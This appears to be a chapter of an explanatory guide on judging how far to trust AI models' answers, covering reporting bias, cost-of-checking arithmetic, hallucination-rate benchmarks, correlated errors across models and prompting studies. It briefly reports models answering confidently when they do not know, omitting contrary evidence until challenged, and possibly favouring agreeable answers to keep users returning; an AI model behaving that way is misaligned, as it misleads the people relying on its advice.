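People also reveal what they know by using the models. A lawyer who corrects a draft contract for a real case shows which clause she would never accept. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that AI laboratories are taking companies' know-how (Nolan, 2026). He has a commercial interest, since Microsoft sells AI services to the same companies, but the mechanism is plausible. Contracts with business customers commonly rule out training on their data. Consumers have less protection, and Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that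 few rules govern what AI companies do with the details people share. The knowledge most likely to reach AI companies this way belongs to people who use consumer accounts for work, such as sole traders and employees who ignore company policy. Even then, the conversation often ends before anyone knows whether the advice worked.

A model that learns from outcomes could in principle rediscover a secret method without anyone selling it the knowledge. Trading seems an ideal case because share prices are public. Wang's trading agents found no such method, although they were not trained on the results of their trades. If a firm did train a model that could beat the market, it would have the same reason as before to keep the model private, so learning from outcomes may create new secrets as well as expose old ones.

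A firm that refuses to sell its documents can also give a model access to them under a confidentiality agreement. The model would then draw on them when answering the firm's own staff, but not when answering anyone else.

A developer could test how much private knowledge a general model acquires from a company archive by training one copy of the model on the archive, another on expert-written examples of the same cost, and a third on neither, then comparing all three on unpublished tasks from a different company. The comparison would show whether the archive contains transferable knowledge or only the habits of one office.

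The other test needs no help from a developer. A firm could write 50 questions whose answers its staff know and outsiders should not, and keep both the questions and answers secret. Each year it would ask the newest public models and a few capable people who have never worked there. If the models scored about the same as the outsiders, the firm's knowledge would still be secret. If the models began to score higher, either the knowledge would be leaking or the models would be working it out, and the result would be much the same for the firm. The firm should use an account whose terms forbid the developer to keep the questions or train on them, since a precise question can reveal much of its answer.

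## Deciding how much weight to give a model's judgement

A firm that keeps a secret set of test questions can track what models know about its trade from year to year. Someone who has to sign a contract by Friday has one answer on a screen and perhaps an hour to spend on it. Four questions help to use that hour well:

1. Has anyone published the knowledge that would settle the matter?
2. Who had a reason to slant what they published?
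3. Is there a cheap way to check the answer?
4. What would a mistake cost?

The first two questions help estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong, and in which direction. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short tutorial for users, describes models' knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche. That is a fair guide to the first question but doesn't help with the second, since plane crashes are also a well-covered topic. If the deciding facts are in somebody's private files, the model's answer is an informed guess, and it makes sense to go straight to looking for the files or another way to check it.

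The last two questions decide what to do about the doubt. A check is worth making when

cost of the check < chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error.

Suppose a building manager thinks a model's advice has a one in five chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost £4,000, and a call to the manufacturer would catch three quarters of mistakes. The call is worth up to £600 (0.2 × 0.75 × 4,000), so he should make it. The inputs are guesses, but in most real cases one option is better by as wide a margin as it is here, so doubling or halving a guess doesn't change the decision.

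### Three requests

If a saver asks a model which ten shares will beat the market over the next year, the list deserves almost no weight, however sensible the reasoning looks. Stock-picking methods that work tend to stay private, and much of the public writing comes from people with funds or newsletters to sell. The saver also has no easy way to check the list, because a year's return is mostly luck, and a mistake could cost them a good part of their savings.

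The same saver could safely ask how much a yearly fee of 1.5% takes from a lump sum over thirty years. It takes about 36% of the final amount, and the saver can check this in a spreadsheet in a few minutes.

A patient whose doctor has suggested an antidepressant from the 1990s asks a model how well it works. Only some of the trials were published, and companies, researchers and journals all had reasons to prefer the favourable ones. Turner and colleagues corrected for this using the FDA's files, so the patient can ask the model for the effect according to those files and compare the reply with the paper. After that check, the model's account of the average benefit deserves a good deal of trust. Its judgement deserves less weight on whether this patient should take the drug, because the answer depends on their history and other medicines, the only direct check is weeks of treatment, and a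 mistake could be serious. That decision belongs with someone who has the patient's notes and can see the patient.

A maintenance engineer asks a model for likely reasons why a pump loses pressure on hot afternoons. Nobody has published anything about this particular pump. General advice about pumps is easy to find, though suppliers may favour explanations that call for a new part, and forums overrepresent strange faults. But the engineer can test the first suggestion with a gauge in ten minutes, so it would be worth trying even if such suggestions were right only one time in four. If testing it meant draining a line full of acid, the same suggestion would need much better support.

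The model probably knows more about the antidepressant than about the pump, yet the engineer can act on its answer sooner.

### Where public theory and checking are enough

Mathematics and theoretical physics are the most favourable fields for a model. AI agents have solved famous open problems, including two cited in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026): the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and a well-known conjecture about percolation, the mathematics of how fluid seeps through a porous material. Both have proofs in a form that a computer can check, so a reader can rely on the checker without having to trust the model.

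Chandra and colleagues' own test had 50 unpublished research calculations in physics that would each take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3. Without web search, it got 46 right. The problems applied known methods to new cases, so the theory was public, and nearly everything else the model needed was in the question. The answers were numbers that would be hard to guess.

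At first the team thought Astra had made several more mistakes. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. If a model and an expert disagree about a calculation, it is sensible to redo it.

The one problem that Astra failed, along with every other model, asked it to work backwards from a curve to the equation that had produced it. The physicist who set the problem knew the equation, but the model had only the curve. The wording was also a little tricky. Many professional questions also require working backwards, from an effect to its cause. A cracked seal or a fall in sales has many possible causes, and a more capable model may list them better, but choosing between them takes evidence that may exist only in a logbook or somebody's memory. Astra's 98% is therefore very weak evidence of how well it would answer a question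 such as which local subcontractors finish on time.

Some of the other models' mistakes could easily occur in ordinary advice. On a problem set in four dimensions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 both used formulas from a related paper that hold only in five. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the problems, once took its starting data from a published paper when the question had supplied different data. It made this mistake only when it had access to the web. The equivalent in a building survey would be using a textbook value for heat loss when the client had given a measured one. It takes a minute to check whether an answer uses the numbers in the question.

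Checking a model's answer also doesn't show clients whether they asked the right question. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting. Good advisers make a similar switch when they tell a client that the real problem is not the one the client asked about.

### Correcting a skewed estimate

Some answers are hard to check but lean in a known direction. If someone has measured a model's pass-through, *k*, on similar questions with known answers, they can take the slant out again:

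corrected log-odds = model's log-odds − *k* · ln(reporting ratio).

Suppose a model puts the success rate at 72% in the invented trade, where successes are six times as likely as failures to be published. The log-odds of 72% are 0.94, and the correction subtracts *k* times ln 6, which is 1.79. If *k* is 1, the corrected log-odds are −0.85, or 30%. If *k* is 0.5, they are 0.05, or about 51%. If *k* is 0, the estimate stays at 72%.

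Usually nobody has measured *k*. Splitting the difference and reporting 51% would be arbitrary, because the evidence on real models doesn't favour any one value. The newest models hardly exaggerated when they forecast the results of economists' trials, while every model in the *Crucible* tests overestimated chemical yields on average. A model may also have discounted the suppliers' claims already, in which case a second discount creates a new error. If the model correctly estimates a rate of 72%, a correction with *k* = 1 lowers the estimate to 30%.

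An unmeasured *k* should therefore widen the range. The client can say the rate is probably between 30% and 72%, with the model's own figure at the optimistic end. The reporting ratio is usually a guess too, and if it might be as high as 12, the bottom of the range drops to about 18%.

A range this wide may still be enough to decide. If the project is worth doing at any success rate above 15%, the client can go ahead without knowing *k*. If it needs a success rate of 50%, further arithmetic on the model's answer can't settle the question, and the client would do better to gather evidence directly, for instance by asking the supplier for a full customer list and ringing ten people chosen at random from it.

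Even a well-measured *k* is an average over many questions. If single answers typically miss the fitted line by half a unit of log-odds, a corrected estimate of 51% could easily correspond to anything from 39% to 63%. The correction is more useful to someone with forty estimates, such as a company budgeting for a year's projects, because much of the scatter cancels out.

### How often models guess

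It would help if models declined to answer whenever they didn't know, and some do this far more than others. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields that include law, health, business and engineering. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it declined to answer or answered only in part. The OpenAI figures in the table come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

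| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4 |

Opus 5.5 was wrong in about 21% of the outright answers it gave, not 50% as its rate might suggest, and Carbon was wrong in about 7%. These figures come from combining the rates with the firm's net score, which is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net score was 48 for Opus 5.5 and 54 for Carbon, which implies that Opus 5.5 got about 65% of questions right and 17% wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Opus 5.5 therefore answered more questions correctly, but an answer from Carbon was more likely to be true. GPT-6.2 Astra has both strengths, since only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions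 correctly.

The test covers published facts. For an earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The rates therefore can't be used to judge a model's answers to questions whose answers are private, and are of little use for judging its estimates of frequencies, such as how often building jobs overrun. A model that has learned a skewed frequency from public text can give it as an answer, so a low guessing rate doesn't protect against reporting bias. The rates also don't show whether a model's wrong answers lean in one direction.

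If a model doesn't admit when it doesn't know something, asking it the same question again is a poor way to find out. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed graduate-level science questions that models had each answered 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question were the same, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard, but repeating a question won't expose a newer model's consistent mistakes either.

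### Whether better prompts help

People who write about using models often recommend asking for base rates, examples of failure, or the objections an experienced practitioner would raise. The evidence for this advice is thin. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) added 37 instructions to a plain request for a forecast and tried each on 100 questions with four models from 2024. The models' average squared errors were between 0.21 and 0.23 (lower is better).

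Telling a model to start with how often similar events had happened improved the score by 0.011, and a related instruction about frequencies improved it by 0.014. A premortem, in which the model imagines that its forecast has failed and explains why, improved it by 0.008. All of these gains were small enough to be chance. Telling the model that it was an expert forecaster made no difference, and telling it to use Bayesian reasoning made the score significantly worse, by 0.030.

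Base rates are also less reliable where public text is slanted, because the rate a model recalls may come from the same text, so its source matters. A rate from a complete register is a good starting point, while one from suppliers' case studies repeats the slant and makes it look more credible.

In at least one case, asking a model whether it could be wrong brought out evidence it had omitted. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT about the "too much choice" effect, the popular finding that people offered more options choose less often or end up less satisfied. The first answer described the effect, its causes and the evidence for it, but left out a review of 50 experiments that had put the average effect at "virtually zero". When Hills asked "could you be wrong?", the model described the controversy. The same question led it to recognise that a disease it had just discussed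 was probably fictional. Both times the model evidently had the information but didn't use it until asked, like the models that could recognise spin in medical abstracts but were still swayed by it.

Hills repeated each case more than ten times with similar results. But every case began with a faulty or incomplete answer, so the demonstration can't show how often the question would lead a model to abandon a correct one.

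General warnings against bias can make models less accurate. In *CogBias*, such warnings lowered three models' average accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on questions about the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell winners and keep losers, and by 16.6 points on mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently according to where it came from. They raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the illusion of control, people's belief that they can influence chance events. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) had more success with step-by-step guidance for revising an answer, which reduced bias in three models. But it studied stereotypes, and correcting a stereotype might not teach a model practical facts such as how often boilers fail.

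None of these experiments tested asking a model for a practitioner's objection. The closest instructions, which Schoenegger and colleagues tested, were to simulate a debate and to simulate a dialogue, and neither improved the forecasts. Asking for an objection is still worth a minute, because the reply may include something the client can check. For example, if the model replies that an installer would ask whether the promised savings assume that nobody opens a window, the client can ask the supplier. If the model finds no serious objection, its answer is no more likely to be true.

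### Asking a second model

A second model's agreement, like a second doctor's, adds confidence only to the extent that the two would make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

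The problem was worse in a test of one professional field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a client without the answer key could not have known which one.

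A formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. If there are *n* models and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, then

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models acting as judges. That makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

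Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two models both accept as

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each accepts on its own and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. They found an average *ρ* of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Take two models that each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With the same-family correlation the figure is 4.2%, and with the lower one it is still 3.3%.

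The measured difference was about as small. Pairs of models from the same family shared errors on 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. Those figures come from programs that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With a second way of reading the verdict, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Choosing a second model for its accuracy is better than choosing one just because it comes from a different family.

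Agreement between models should count for even less on questions where public text is slanted, because models from different companies learn largely from the same web. If suppliers' success stories have raised one model's estimate, they have probably raised the other's. Disagreement is more informative, since at least one of the two must be wrong, and asking a second model takes very little effort.

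Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The tester gives a model a claim and its opposite in separate conversations, for example "most of these systems meet their savings target" and "most of these systems miss it". If the model accepts both, it is wrong about at least one. In their tests, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. In the remaining errors, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which this check cannot distinguish from knowledge.

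### The human alternative

A model's faults matter only in comparison with what the client would do otherwise, such as asking a professional, searching the web or deciding alone. Professionals read much of the same text, so the published antidepressant trials would have misled a conscientious doctor as easily as a naive model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models with the users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Across five topics, the pattern of human bias before ChatGPT's release closely resembled the models' (correlation 0.87). Five topics are very few, but the result fits Spiro's explanation that the models inherited these biases from human writing.

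The combined human forecast was nevertheless far more accurate. Its average squared error on 568 questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. The models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and they saw only the question and some background, while the forecasters could follow the news. Still, a crowd of practised forecasters is a very good adviser, partly because its members make different mistakes. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, although that figure is somewhat inflated because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Hardly anyone replacing a boiler can consult such a crowd, so for most people the comparison is between a model and one adviser.

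That adviser may have an interest in the answer. An installer earns more from a new system than from a repair, and a fund manager collects a fee whether or not the fund beats the index. A model earns no commission on the boiler it recommends, but many of the people who wrote about boilers in its training text did. Its developer also benefits when users come back, which could favour agreeable answers. An adviser's interests can also protect the client, since an engineer who signs a drawing can be sued over it and a local builder needs his neighbours to recommend him.

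An adviser's main advantage is unpublished experience, so it makes sense to spend the consultation on that. A model can explain the research beforehand, point out what a quotation leaves out and suggest what to ask. The adviser can then say what went wrong on the last ten jobs and what it cost to put right. If the case is well documented, the model may also judge the file better, as o1 did with the emergency patients' notes, although somebody had to examine those patients before the notes could be written.

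The four questions work just as well on people. An installer who has fitted forty of these heating systems and can show the meter readings for all of them is better evidence than any model. If he only remembers that most customers seemed pleased, his evidence has a reporting bias too, because unhappy customers may have called someone else.
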